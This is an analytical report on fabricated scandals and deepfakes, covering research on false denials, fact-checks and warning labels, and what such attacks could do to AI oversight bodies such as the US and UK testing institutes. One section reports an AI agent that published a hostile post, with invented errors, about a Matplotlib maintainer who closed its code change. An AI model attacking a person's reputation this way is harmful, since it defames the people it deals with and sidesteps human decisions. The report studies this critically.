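The accused person usually responds before the institution does. A guilty person may falsely call genuine evidence fake, and the support they keep by doing so is called the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested this effect in five experiments with 15,287 Americans between February 2021 and November 2022 (*The Liar's Dividend*, 2024).

Participants read about or watched one of four real scandals in which politicians no longer in office made insensitive or embarrassing remarks. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw an invented statement in which the politician called the story false or the video a deepfake. One version of the statement stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and the other blamed the politician's opponents.

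When the scandal was presented as text, the first version of the lie raised support for the politician by an effect size of 0.17 and the second by 0.21. In the first experiment, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat less hostile.

The lie produced no significant gain in support against video in three of the four tests. In the fourth, run just after the 2022 elections, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14.

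It is less clear that the false denial worked by changing what people believed. When Schiff and colleagues asked directly whether the politician "really said" the words, 44% of people who saw no response agreed, compared with 35% or 36% of those who saw a false denial. Their earlier, vaguer questions about belief gave mixed results.

Another of the five experiments compared the lie with an apology and with a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation. The lie produced 0.10 more support than the apology. The plain denial didn't do significantly better than the apology or significantly worse than the lie, so calling a story fake news may add little to simply denying it.

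PsyPost's *Partisanship trumps ethics* describes three further studies in which people preferred politicians of their own party who denied or justified misconduct, partly because they expected a scandal handled this way to do the party less harm. Admitting the misconduct didn't significantly hurt the politician, but it helped less than denying or justifying it.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (2026), doubted that video was so safe from false denials. They noted that participants were somewhat familiar with half of the videos Schiff and colleagues used, which may have made them harder to persuade. In a German-language study in early 2024, they showed 182 people a genuine clip of one of two US state politicians slurring their speech and told them the politician was allegedly drunk. Participants then read either a false claim that the clip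 was a deepfake or an apology.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | After the deepfake claim | After the apology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leadership ability, Dade Phelan | 4.39 | 2.97 |
| Leadership ability, Robin Comey | 4.07 | 3.01 |
| Belief that the Phelan clip was manipulated | 5.21 | 4.09 |
| Belief that the Comey clip was manipulated | 4.12 | 3.32 |

The gap in leadership ratings has an effect size of about 1, roughly ten times the gap between lie and apology in the American experiment. Grohmann and colleagues had no group in which the politician stayed silent, so the gap may exist because the apology lowered the ratings, not because the lie raised them. An apology for being drunk at work admits to something that bears directly on leadership. The researchers attribute only about a sixth of the gap to people's belief that the clip was manipulated.

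So the two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a false deepfake claim can work only slightly better than silence but much better than a confession. The German-language sample was also small, and its participants were young, mostly students, and judged foreign politicians few of them knew.

### When the denial is true

People in these experiments couldn't tell that the politicians were lying, so they should react much the same way to an honest person who denies a fake. Judging by the American evidence, a true denial would recover some support after a false written story, but little or none after a convincing video. Schiff and colleagues write that people who rebut real deepfakes may find there is "no truth-teller's dividend either".

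Even the best result against video, 0.14, would offset less than half of the 0.30 that Ursula von der Leyen lost because of the deepfake, though the two studies measured different things.

Denials may have become more credible since then. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in February 2021 to 8% in November 2022, and the tools have become much better. But more credible denials help guilty people as much as innocent ones, and each false denial that works encourages more of them.

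Suppose there is an even chance that a clip is genuine, and that every innocent person denies it. If only half of guilty people also deny it, a denial lowers the chance of guilt from 50% to 33%. If nine in ten do, a denial lowers it only to 47%, so the museum's board and donors learn almost nothing when its director calls the clip a deepfake.

An innocent person or institution needs something a liar can't easily copy, such as records of where the director was that day, or an offer to let outsiders examine the director's phone, which a guilty person would have good reason not to make. At Pikesville, a true denial alone failed to convince many readers.

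Apologising for a fake is riskier than denying it. In the American experiment, people believed the scandal more after an apology than after a denial, by 0.33 when the denial called the scandal misinformation and by 0.25 when it was a plain denial. An institution that tries to reassure the people insulted in a fake can easily seem to confirm that it is real, as Eiswert alleged his superintendent did, unless it says plainly that it doesn't yet know whether the recording is real.

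These experiments didn't measure the risk that a false denial is exposed, because participants gave their ratings before anybody proved the politician wrong. A museum that vouches for a guilty director might gain support for a week and still pay the full $1 million when the collector's bank records come out. If the director is innocent, no such records exist, so a board with good evidence of a forgery risks much less by defending the director early.

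## What remains after the fake is exposed

A person's own denial is weak evidence, because a guilty person would issue one too. A correction from a newspaper, a fact-checker or the police should work better, but two experiments with fake videos of politicians reached opposite conclusions about whether fact-checks repair the damage.

### Two fact-checks, two results

Dan found that a journalistic fact-check substantially reduced, and even eliminated, the harm that fake videos about sex, corruption or prejudice did to attitudes, emotions and voting intentions. Petrova reported on experiments with fakes of Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma, in which some participants saw a fact-check straight after the video, in the format that professional news organisations use. It made them even less likely to think the footage was real, but their ratings of the politicians did not recover. A media literacy warning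 before the video, with tips on spotting fabricated news, had almost no measurable effect.

The most likely reason is that a fact-check can remove only the harm that depends on belief. Viewers had largely seen through the Pelosi and Buma fakes already. Dan's politician was fictitious, so nothing viewers knew contradicted the scandal, and more of them probably believed it. In the table, which uses invented numbers, a viewer who believes a fake rates the politician 20 points lower out of 100, and a viewer who sees through it still rates the politician 4 points lower.

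| | Plausible fake | Implausible fake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Viewers who believe it | 80% | 10% |
| Average loss before the fact-check | 16.8 points | 5.6 points |
| Average loss after a fact-check that convinces everyone | 4 points | 4 points |
| Share of the damage removed | 76% | 29% |

The same 4 points remain in both cases, but researchers would probably describe the two results very differently. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25, the remaining 4 points are an effect size of 0.16, which takes about 610 people per group to detect reliably. In a smaller study, the plausible fake's damage might seem to have vanished. Detecting the fact-check's 1.6-point benefit in the second column would take about 3,800 people per group, so it could easily look like no benefit.

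The content of the fact-checks may also matter. Petrova describes the ones about Pelosi and Buma as point-by-point refutations of the statements in the videos. Showing that a statement is false doesn't show that the politician never made it. This can't be the whole explanation, since participants became more doubtful about the footage itself. A test would need to vary both the plausibility of the fake and the wording of the fact-check within one experiment, which neither study seems to have done.

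### Belief echoes

A belief echo is a bad impression that stays after the person accepts that the accusation was false. Thorson (2016), in *Belief Echoes*, found such impressions in three experiments, even when the correction came immediately. In one study, a false allegation said that a fictional candidate had taken donations from a convicted felon. People who read the allegation and its correction still rated the candidate lower than people who had read neither, but only if the candidate belonged to the opposing party, according to Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Did he or didn’t he?*

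Thorson's doctoral dissertation, also called *Belief Echoes* (2014), describes two ways an echo can form. An affective echo is largely unconscious and arises because the accusation affects people's feelings more than the correction does. A cognitive echo forms through reasoning, as when a voter accepts that the felon never gave the candidate any money but decides that other bad stories about the candidate are more likely to be true. The experiments suggested that affective echoes form whatever the voter's party, while cognitive echoes are more likely when the false story fits what the voter already thought.

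The reasoning behind a cognitive echo is sound only if people tell false stories about the guilty more often than about the innocent. That may once have been roughly true of rumours, but it is a poor assumption about deepfakes, because anyone can make one about anyone.

Belief echoes don't always appear. In an experiment by Ecker and Rodricks, people read that a fictional student had slapped his girlfriend, and a retraction completely undid the damage to their opinion of him. Mickelberg and colleagues ran three experiments in which participants read 27 statements about a man called John. One statement described something discreditable, such as an affair with his best friend's wife, and for some participants a later statement retracted it. An echo appeared in one experiment, but participants in the other two fully discounted the accusation. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that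 a mistaken diagnosis of schizophrenia or depression kept lowering opinions of a patient after a clear retraction.

Mickelberg and colleagues suspect that a fake's lasting effect depends on whether people link the person to a social category. Participants may already have distrusted opposing politicians or held prejudices about mental illness, but they had no such view of John. If this is right, the fakes whose effects last longest are those that match an existing suspicion about the person's group. Alfie Malone, who shared the Pikesville clip, had such a suspicion.

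The most thorough evidence on politicians comes from Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024), *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*. Their main analyses covered 437 Americans in one experiment and 517 in another. Participants read short biographies of fictional candidates and then mock social media posts. For some candidates, the posts included an accusation followed by a factual refutation. Participants rated these candidates lower than those who were never accused.

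The effect size was 0.56 in the first experiment and 0.50 in the second. It fell to 0.27 in both after 20 to 30 minutes, and in the second it was still 0.27 two days later. These figures divide the loss by the spread of each person's own differences between candidates, so they aren't comparable with the 0.30 that Ursula von der Leyen lost. About half of the echo faded within half an hour, and the rest did not measurably shrink over two days. The harm to Pelosi and Buma had mostly faded within a week, so what was left may not last much longer, at least when nobody repeats the story.

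Forgetting the correction doesn't explain the echo. Participants remembered accusations better than refutations, but the echo persisted when Cohen and colleagues counted only candidates whose posts a participant had remembered correctly. People who were younger, relied more on intuition or knew less about digital media were more vulnerable. Political orientation made no difference, though the posts contained few party cues. The echo appeared even though all the candidates were fictitious, which weakens the idea that Dan's fact-check worked simply because nobody knew its subject.

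### Warning labels on AI videos

A warning label reaches people before the fake does, which should give it an advantage over a fact-check. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the first two, participants saw what looked like secret footage of a fictional local official, John Carter, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. Participants then rated the person's guilt from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes).

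The second experiment used a deepfake and a genuine video with the same script. It gave some participants either a general warning that deepfakes exist or a specific warning that the video was a deepfake. The specific warning was false when the video was genuine.

| Warning | Guilt rating after the deepfake | Guilt rating after the genuine video |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| Deepfakes exist | 0.73 | 1.49 |
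| This video is a deepfake | 0.62 | 1.29 |

A comparison group, for whom background noise hid the incriminating words, gave Carter a rating of −0.29. The deepfake therefore raised the rating by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 with the specific warning, so the warning removed a little over 60% of the effect.

In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who were warned that the video was a deepfake agreed that it was one. More surprisingly, their average guilt rating was 0.87, the same as for all 75, and more than half of them cited the video's content as their reason for thinking Carter guilty. Such a person might think the face is false but still remember a confession in detail.

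This doesn't prove that people knowingly rely on worthless evidence. The group who agreed seems to include people who answered only "maybe yes", and for them "maybe guilty" is a reasonable verdict. Carter was also fictional, so participants had almost nothing but the confession to judge him by, and some may have treated it as part of the plot. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge they can't rule this out, although participants' written explanations didn't suggest it. The experiment is a better guide to a fake of an obscure official than to one of Pelosi, whom viewers know from years of other footage.

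Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) confirmed the basic result with much larger samples in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*. Each of their two experiments involved 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run, and most then saw an AI-generated witness name a local politician as the driver. A warning that the video was a likely deepfake reduced belief in the politician's guilt but did not eliminate it. In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the witness had convictions for fraud. Together, the warning and the convictions cut the video's effect by only about half, compared with an unlabelled video of a witness introduced as a respected doctor.

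Spearing and colleagues suggest why a retraction often clears a person like John but not this politician. An accusation about a specific event explains something, in this case who was driving, and withdrawing it leaves that unexplained. People dislike such gaps and may keep a discredited explanation when they have no better one. In earlier research on a fictional warehouse fire, people kept blaming badly stored chemicals after a retraction, unless they also learned that the real cause was arson.

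Labels can also weaken true accusations. Both warnings lowered Carter's guilt rating after the genuine video. The general warning did so without making people more likely to think the video was fake, while the false specific warning convinced some people that it was. In the third experiment, the false label's effect on guilt ratings was too small to distinguish from chance. Still, an institution that hastily labels a genuine recording a deepfake may help a guilty colleague keep support.

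### Corrections and the institution

None of these studies measured a correction's effect on an institution. Dan, Cohen and their colleagues asked about politicians. Clark and Lewandowsky came closest by asking whether John Carter was fit to hold a public position. People who saw the labelled deepfake judged him much less suitable than the comparison group did, but nobody asked them about the local government that employed him.

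The nearest evidence is the recovery of United Airlines' shares after the false report of bankruptcy, but that story accused no individual.

An experiment would need about 9,800 people in each group to detect the institution's loss if a correction leaves the person with a loss of 0.16, as in the example above, and a quarter of that passes to the institution.

More of the damage to a real institution could still remain than this suggests, because the correction is usually about the person. The police cleared Eric Eiswert of saying the words in the Pikesville recording, but that did not settle how the school treated Black and Jewish children. Parents who had discussed that question for three months may have heard several true stories, and a forensic report on the recording gives no reason to discount those stories. This would resemble a cognitive belief echo, with the school in place of the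 candidate.

### Blame for the maker

Naming the maker might help the victim by filling the gap that a retraction leaves. People who hear only that a clip is fake are left wondering where it came from, and learning that a colleague under investigation made it gives them a new explanation. Spearing and colleagues propose testing whether warnings work better when they include the maker's motive. At Pikesville, though, naming the maker didn't calm everyone who had believed the clip.

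The maker of the fake may also belong to a party, which could then lose support too. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* reports three relevant American studies by Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke. In the first, a survey of 1,199 people, 72% were worried about the use of deepfakes to attack opponents and 68% thought it broke campaign norms.

The disapproval did not measurably lower people's ratings of the parties. In an experiment with 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents, some people read about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates, some read about the same by Republican candidates, and others read nothing. Partisans who read about their own side saw a breach of norms, but neither they nor independents and opponents rated the party lower. The researchers also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter, and found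 no substantial shift in any group. This is stronger evidence of little or no effect than a nonsignificant result alone.

People blamed the technology instead. In a separate experiment with 1,985 people, 38% of those who read about deceptive campaigning supported a complete stop to AI development and use, compared with 29% of those who read nothing. In the experiment with partisans, Democrats became more supportive of a ban regardless of which party had been deceptive.

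These participants read a short description of deception in general. They had not been fooled themselves, and the text did not single out an innocent victim to feel sorry for. A voter who believed a fake of her own candidate for a week, and then learned that the other party had made it, would have more reason to be angry. The finding may also not hold in less polarised countries with more parties.

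The person who makes the fake seems to fare worse than their party. Thorson's dissertation reports two experiments in which politicians suffered consequences for making false claims. Together with the American party ratings, this suggests that the damage stays mostly with the accuser, but the two sets of experiments used different stories and measures, so they can't show how much of it passes to the party.

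People who make political content appear to expect some blame. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers, political consultants and other creators in Taiwan and India tended to make their use of AI obvious or promotional, to limit legal and reputational harm. Anonymous accounts have no name to protect, so they lack this reason for restraint.

None of these studies tested whether blame passes to a state. Such an effect would be hard to find where relations are already hostile. In March 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, a crude deepfake showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender. Ukrainians who blamed Russia for it probably had little goodwill towards Russia left to lose.

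### Two elections in October 2025

Days before the Dutch parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, the press revealed that two MPs from the far-right Party for Freedom (PVV) were behind a Facebook page that published AI-generated images of Frans Timmermans, who led the joint list of the Greens and Labour. One image showed police taking him away in handcuffs. Geert Wilders, the PVV's leader, publicly apologised to Timmermans.

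The election results don't show whether the fake images hurt the makers' party, the PVV, or Timmermans's list. The PVV fell from 37 seats to 26. Timmermans's list fell from 25 to 20, and he resigned as its leader on election night. But the PVV had brought down the governing coalition in June, and many voters were switching parties for reasons unrelated to a Facebook page.

Voters give extra weight to condemnation from a politician's own party, so Wilders's apology may have fixed the blame on the two MPs and spared the party, or it may have made many more people aware of what the MPs had done.

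A fake news bulletin circulated in Ireland a few days before the presidential election of 24 October 2025. It imitated RTÉ, the public broadcaster, and seemed to show Catherine Connolly, an independent candidate, withdrawing from the race. Connolly condemned it as an attempt to mislead voters and complained to the electoral commission. Meta took the video down.

The Connolly deepfake was not strictly a fabricated scandal, because withdrawing from an election isn't wrongdoing. She could also easily disprove it by continuing to campaign. Its maker was unknown, so voters had no party to blame. RTÉ may have been the institution most exposed, because the fake relied on its credibility and viewers who were fooled might trust its next genuine bulletin a little less.

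Connolly won with about 63% of first-preference votes. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) argues that people have overestimated the influence of generative AI on election outcomes. Her victory is consistent with that view but only weakly supports it. She had been well ahead in the polls and won by more than 30 points, so she would still have won if a fake had reduced her share by two or three points.

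## The bodies that oversee AI as targets

An oversight body is a public or independent organisation that tests, regulates or audits AI systems. Most are only a few years old. Researchers do not seem to have measured how a real or fake scandal about a staff member affects such a body, so any assessment of the risk has to draw on research about politicians, judges and other officials.

### The main bodies in late 2026

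The main American AI testing body is a small unit of NIST, the national standards agency within the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its emphasis from safety to standards and innovation, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. By November 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name uses "Super Intelligence", the term an executive order now prescribes across the executive branch, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*.

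The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). AI companies submit their models to it voluntarily. It has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

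It also lacks a permanent director. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, and dropped him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The department then expected to announce a new director within weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but in November the head of NIST was still also serving as director.

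Britain's AI Security Institute also tests leading models before release. It reports having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and in October the government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Its two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, became vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

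The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The Commission can fine those companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. METR, a nonprofit in California, has no legal powers. It measures what models can do on their own, and it needs their makers' permission to test unreleased models.

Whether a body has legal powers or relies on voluntary access matters more than its size. The AI Office would keep its legal powers even if its head became widely despised across Europe. A body that relies on voluntary access could lose much of its usefulness if a few companies decided that working with it had become embarrassing.

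### How well the public knows and trusts them

Pollsters rarely ask about these bodies by name, so there is little direct evidence of how many people have heard of them. Probably few Americans could name a centre that has had three names and, in 2026 alone, three heads. Even the White House left it out when announcing Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing cyber vulnerabilities, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*.

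Polls instead measure trust in governments to regulate AI. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 62% of Americans had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. In a spring 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI. Americans were almost evenly split, with 44% trusting their country and 47% not. Across the 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

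These polls predate the upheaval at the American centre, and they measure trust in a government or a country. Someone can distrust Washington on AI without having any opinion of the people who test models there. Distrust was 15 points higher in one American survey than in the other. Opinion may have moved a little between them, but most of that gap probably comes from the wording of the questions.

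Obscurity has two opposite effects on the risk. Someone who has never heard of a testing institute has only the accused director to judge it by, which should increase spillover. But fewer people will share a story about an official they have never heard of, and those who do may blame "the government" or "the AI people" and forget the institute at once. Obscurity still doesn't guarantee safety. Eric Eiswert, for example, was unknown outside his suburb until the Pikesville recording.

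### Attacks on people who oversee AI

The clearest recent case of an oversight body losing its leader over a personal association involved no fabrication. MeriTalk, citing The Washington Post, reported that the White House removed Burns after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, a company then in conflict with the administration. PYMNTS, citing The Hill, reported that he lasted four days. The Commerce Department gave a different reason for the change, saying that it had decided to move in another direction and wanted Fall's scientific leadership, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Whichever account is right, Burns's work for Anthropic was a matter of record.

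In a similar earlier dispute, VentureBeat reported in March 2024, citing anonymous sources, that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, to the AI Safety Institute. They objected to his links with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Christiano was later appointed. His links to the movement were real, and people could reasonably disagree about whether they mattered.

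Oversight bodies also face criticism of their work, as they should. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) asked whether the British institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. Critics of the American centre's new reporting arrangement worry that officials could alter or tone down its findings to please the industry. These questions concern independence and effectiveness, and an institution that dismissed them as smears would deserve suspicion.

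As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a fabricated scandal against an AI oversight body, or of a deepfake that shows a member of one doing something discreditable. The record may be incomplete, because someone who receives a fake privately may never report it.

### The agent that attacked a Matplotlib maintainer

The nearest precedent comes from volunteer software development. Matplotlib is a widely used free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. In February 2026 one of its volunteer maintainers, Scott Shambaugh, closed a proposed code change from an account called crabby-rathbun (Willison, 2026). The account belonged to an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to take actions on its own. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had published. In the post, it accused Shambaugh of prejudice and "gatekeeping" and said he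 had rejected the code only because AI agents were not welcome, according to 404 Media.

Part of this was true. Matplotlib requires a human to take part in new code contributions, and Shambaugh had closed the change under that policy. He writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had also set the task aside to give beginners some practice, and had spent longer describing it than doing it himself would have taken. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having, whoever wrote it. But Shambaugh also found obvious factual errors in the agent's posts, of the kind that language models invent. The post fits the definition of a fabricated scandal only loosely, because it was a hostile opinion about a real decision, with some false material mixed in.

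Nobody knows how far a human directed the attack. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent's operator came forward anonymously six days later and called the project a "social experiment". The operator denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand, and described usually sending the agent very short messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's personality file included instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down, and not to be an asshole. Shambaugh, on his blog The Shamblog, estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the post, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI.

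His best evidence for the first explanation is timing. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the post eight hours in, according to a Shamblog post on the forensics. A person could still have sent it instructions during that time, and the operator has an obvious reason to deny it. The AI Incident Database sensibly lists the agent's authorship as an allegation.

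About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to the agent's post rather than to his own account or the full discussion. This suggests that a quick, detailed reply helps, but commenters are not a random sample, and a site's users may have sided with the agent because of who they were rather than which link they followed. Shambaugh spent hours writing a reply the same day and wrote that it had worked "for now".

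He was also better prepared than most people would be on the first morning. He knew how such agents worked, recognised that the author was not an obsessive person who might hurt him, and had already removed his personal details from commercial databases.

Nobody measured whether the post harmed Matplotlib. The accusation concerned a project rule that Shambaugh had applied, so readers who believed it had as much reason to blame the project as to blame him. An official who enforces an AI rule is in the same position, because an attack on the decision is also partly an attack on the body that made the rule.

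A second fabrication followed within days. The technology site Ars Technica published an article about the affair containing quotes from Shambaugh that a senior reporter's AI tool had invented. The site withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised. The quotes accused nobody, so they were not a fabricated scandal, but they caused a real one about the reporter. One reader commented on Shambaugh's blog that it "dissolves my trust in anything they publish going forward". Another said they already trusted particular journalists at the site more than the site itself. The first reaction is spillover and the second points towards containment, though two comments show only that both happen.

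| Case | What was true | What was invented |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removal of Collin Burns, 2026 | He had worked at Anthropic | Nothing on record |
| Objections to Paul Christiano, 2024 | He had links to effective altruism | Nothing on record |
| Questions about the British institute's fitness, 2026 | Demands for regulation had grown | Nothing on record |
| The post about Scott Shambaugh, 2026 | He had rejected the agent's code under a project rule | Some details |
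| Ars Technica's article, 2026 | The dispute it described | Quotes from Shambaugh |

### First threat: public trust falls

Suppose that a convincing fake of a testing institute's director does appear. Multiplying four numbers gives a rough estimate of the average loss of trust in the institute:

*share of the public reached × harm to the person × transfer ratio × share of the harm remaining*

The harm is measured in standard deviations, so the result is too. Suppose the fake reaches 10% of the public and harms the director by 0.30, as much as the deepfake of Ursula von der Leyen harmed her. Suppose also that the transfer ratio is 0.4, as in the Dutch experiment on a politician and his party, and that all of the harm remains. The fall is then 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.4 × 1.00 = 0.012 standard deviations.

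If people's trust follows a bell curve and about half of them would answer "yes" to a yes/no question about trust, a drop of 0.01 standard deviations moves about 0.4% of people from "yes" to "no". A drop of 0.012 therefore lowers the share who trust the institute by about half a percentage point.

None of these inputs comes from an oversight body. The table changes them to show how much each matters.

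| Illustrative scenario | Reached | Harm to the person | Transfer ratio | Remaining | Fall (standard deviations) | Fall (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 10% | 0.30 | 0.4 | 100% | 0.012 | 0.5 |
| Low transfer, as in the experiments with judges | 10% | 0.30 | 0.15 | 100% | 0.0045 | 0.2 |
| Grave charge against a stranger | 10% | 1.5 | 0.15 | 100% | 0.0225 | 0.9 |
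| Nearly everyone hears | 80% | 0.30 | 0.4 | 100% | 0.096 | 3.8 |
| Nearly everyone hears, then a correction | 80% | 0.30 | 0.4 | 40% | 0.038 | 1.5 |

The third row matters because von der Leyen is a poor stand-in for the head of a testing institute. Most viewers already had some idea of her, but they would know the institute's director only from the fake. In the German experiments with invented politicians, the accused lost between 1.5 and 2 standard deviations, but the transfer ratio was much lower. Combining the largest loss from one study with the largest ratio from another would exaggerate the damage, because the two don't seem to occur together.

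The transfer ratio is the most uncertain of the four. The data from the Dutch experiment were consistent with ratios from −0.4 to 1.2, which in the starting case means anything from a gain of half a point to a loss of 1.4 points. The share reached makes a bigger difference in the table, but a polling firm could measure it within days by asking people whether they had heard the story. The share remaining is also uncertain. The 40% in the last row roughly matches the share of a deepfake's effect on guilt ratings that remained after a specific warning.

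Reaching 80% of a country would take a story on the scale of Partygate, which 77% of Scots said they were following closely. A clip about an official in charge of testing chatbots seems unlikely to reach that many people, unless it appears during a disaster that the institute was supposed to prevent.

Ordinary polls would miss nearly all of this. An 80% chance of detecting a 1-point fall requires about 39,000 people in each of two polls, one before the scandal and one after. Two polls of 1,000 people each can reliably detect only falls of about 6 points or more, so even the 3.8-point loss would probably be indistinguishable from chance variation. A steady poll result after a scandal wouldn't show that the institute was undamaged.

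A fall this small is also likely to have only slight effects. *Does Political Trust Matter?* (Devine, 2024) combined 329 results from 61 studies and found that political trust is weakly to moderately related to turnout, vote choice, policy preferences and compliance with rules. It has almost no relationship with protest and other informal participation. Its relationship with views on immigration policy had a strength of about 0.09. If trust were linked as strongly to support for AI regulation, and that link were entirely causal, even the 3.8-point fall would shift support by less than 0.01 standard deviations.

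The true effect could be even smaller, because 77% of Devine's data come from surveys that questioned people only once, which cannot show whether distrust changes people's policy views or the other way round. On this evidence, a single fake about one official is unlikely to turn the public against overseeing AI.

### Second threat: a few people change their minds

An oversight body can survive a half-point drop in public trust far more easily than the loss of one important backer, because its budget, legal status and access to models depend on a small number of legislators, ministers, donors and company executives. Average trust across millions of people does not show whether these few people still support it.

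Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes a handful of officials who shape American AI policy, two of whom had left or were about to leave. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Anthropic's Mythos model could mean for the financial sector, the White House chief of staff was receptive, which helped reopen communication with the company. A fabricated accusation that reached the right official at a bad time could presumably also change the government's dealings with an AI developer, though no such case is on record.

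How much this matters depends on how a decision is made. Suppose five people decide whether to renew an institute's funding, all of them favour it, and a fake has a 10% chance of changing each one's mind.

| Rule for renewing the funding | Chance the fake stops it, if the five decide independently | Chance the fake stops it, if all five always react the same way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All five must agree | 41% | 10% |
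| Three of the five must agree | 0.9% | 10% |

The average change of mind is the same 10% throughout. If one doubter can block the money, a fake can seriously endanger the institute even when most of its supporters are unmoved. A majority vote protects it very well, but only if the five judge the evidence separately. In practice they talk to each other and read the same newspapers, so the real chance would lie somewhere between the columns.

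Unlike the public, decision-makers can call the institute and ask for proof. A senior legislator can see a forensic report or the director's travel records before voting, but may not wait for them. Someone who already wanted to cut the budget has little reason to check, and may find the accusation useful without believing it.

The Burns case is the best real example, even though the information was true. A few people learned or reconsidered one fact about one man, and the centre lost its director within days. Public opinion played no part. The case can't show how the same people would treat a false story, but it shows how quickly a few people can make a decision about a director.

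Politicians may discount an attack from an institute's predictable opponents, as voters do in Dziuda and Howell's model, and give more weight to support from an unlikely source. OpenAI has publicly asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support. But the centre's job is to assess models from companies like OpenAI, so this support could just as easily add to the worry that the testers are too close to the firms.

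### Third threat: staff leave or decline to serve

The third threat can do harm even if people believe the fake only briefly. A forged clip can bring threats to the person's home, and colleagues may conclude that the work isn't worth it.

The most relevant case comes from American elections. In December 2020, allies of Donald Trump publicised surveillance footage from a vote-counting centre in Atlanta and claimed it showed workers pulling illegal ballots from suitcases. The video was a cheapfake, meaning real footage with a false description. Election officials rebutted the claim within about a day, but Ruby Freeman and her daughter Shaye Moss, who appear in the video, received many threats. Freeman left her home for about two months. Moss told a congressional committee in June 2022 that none of the permanent election staff in the video still worked there. In December 2023 a jury ordered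 Rudy Giuliani, who had spread the claim, to pay the two women $148 million.

The case differs from a leaked clip of one director because a sitting president kept repeating the accusation. But it shows that a fabricated scandal about two people can drive out the staff of their office, even after a prompt and correct rebuttal. None of the staff returned after damages were awarded three years later.

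In a 2024 survey by the Brennan Center for Justice, a research and advocacy organisation, 38% of local election officials said they had experienced threats, harassment or abuse. Researchers working with the Bipartisan Policy Center found that the share of local chief election officials who left within a four-year period rose from 28% in 2004 to 39% in 2022. Harassment may have contributed to this rise, but it began long before the threats of 2020, and an ageing workforce and more complicated work could explain much of it.

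Evidence on health officials has the same weakness. Ward, Stone and colleagues studied American public health departments between March 2020 and January 2021. Of the local departments that answered their survey, 57% reported harassment. The researchers also found that 222 officials nationwide had left their posts, 36% of them alongside reports of harassment. Nearly two-thirds left without any such report, and exhaustion from the pandemic would have been reason enough to leave. Harassment was probably one cause among several, but the study can't show how many officials would have stayed without it.

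Oversight bodies may be more exposed than election offices, because their technical staff can easily find other work. Many of the British institute's staff came from OpenAI and Google, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and could presumably return to the industry for more money. But few of them deal with the public, whereas a county election official works in a building that anyone can find.

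If an institute with 100 technical staff loses the only three who can test models for biological risks, it has lost just 3% of those staff but can't run those tests until it replaces them. People who never apply are harder to count. If a job suits ten people in the country and a colleague's ordeal puts off four, the institute will see only a slightly shorter list of candidates and may never learn why.

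A particular worry is that personal attacks could make it harder to recruit a leader. The American centre has had no permanent director since July. Nothing suggests that fear of such attacks is the reason, but a candidate who reads about Burns and Fall already has reasons to hesitate.

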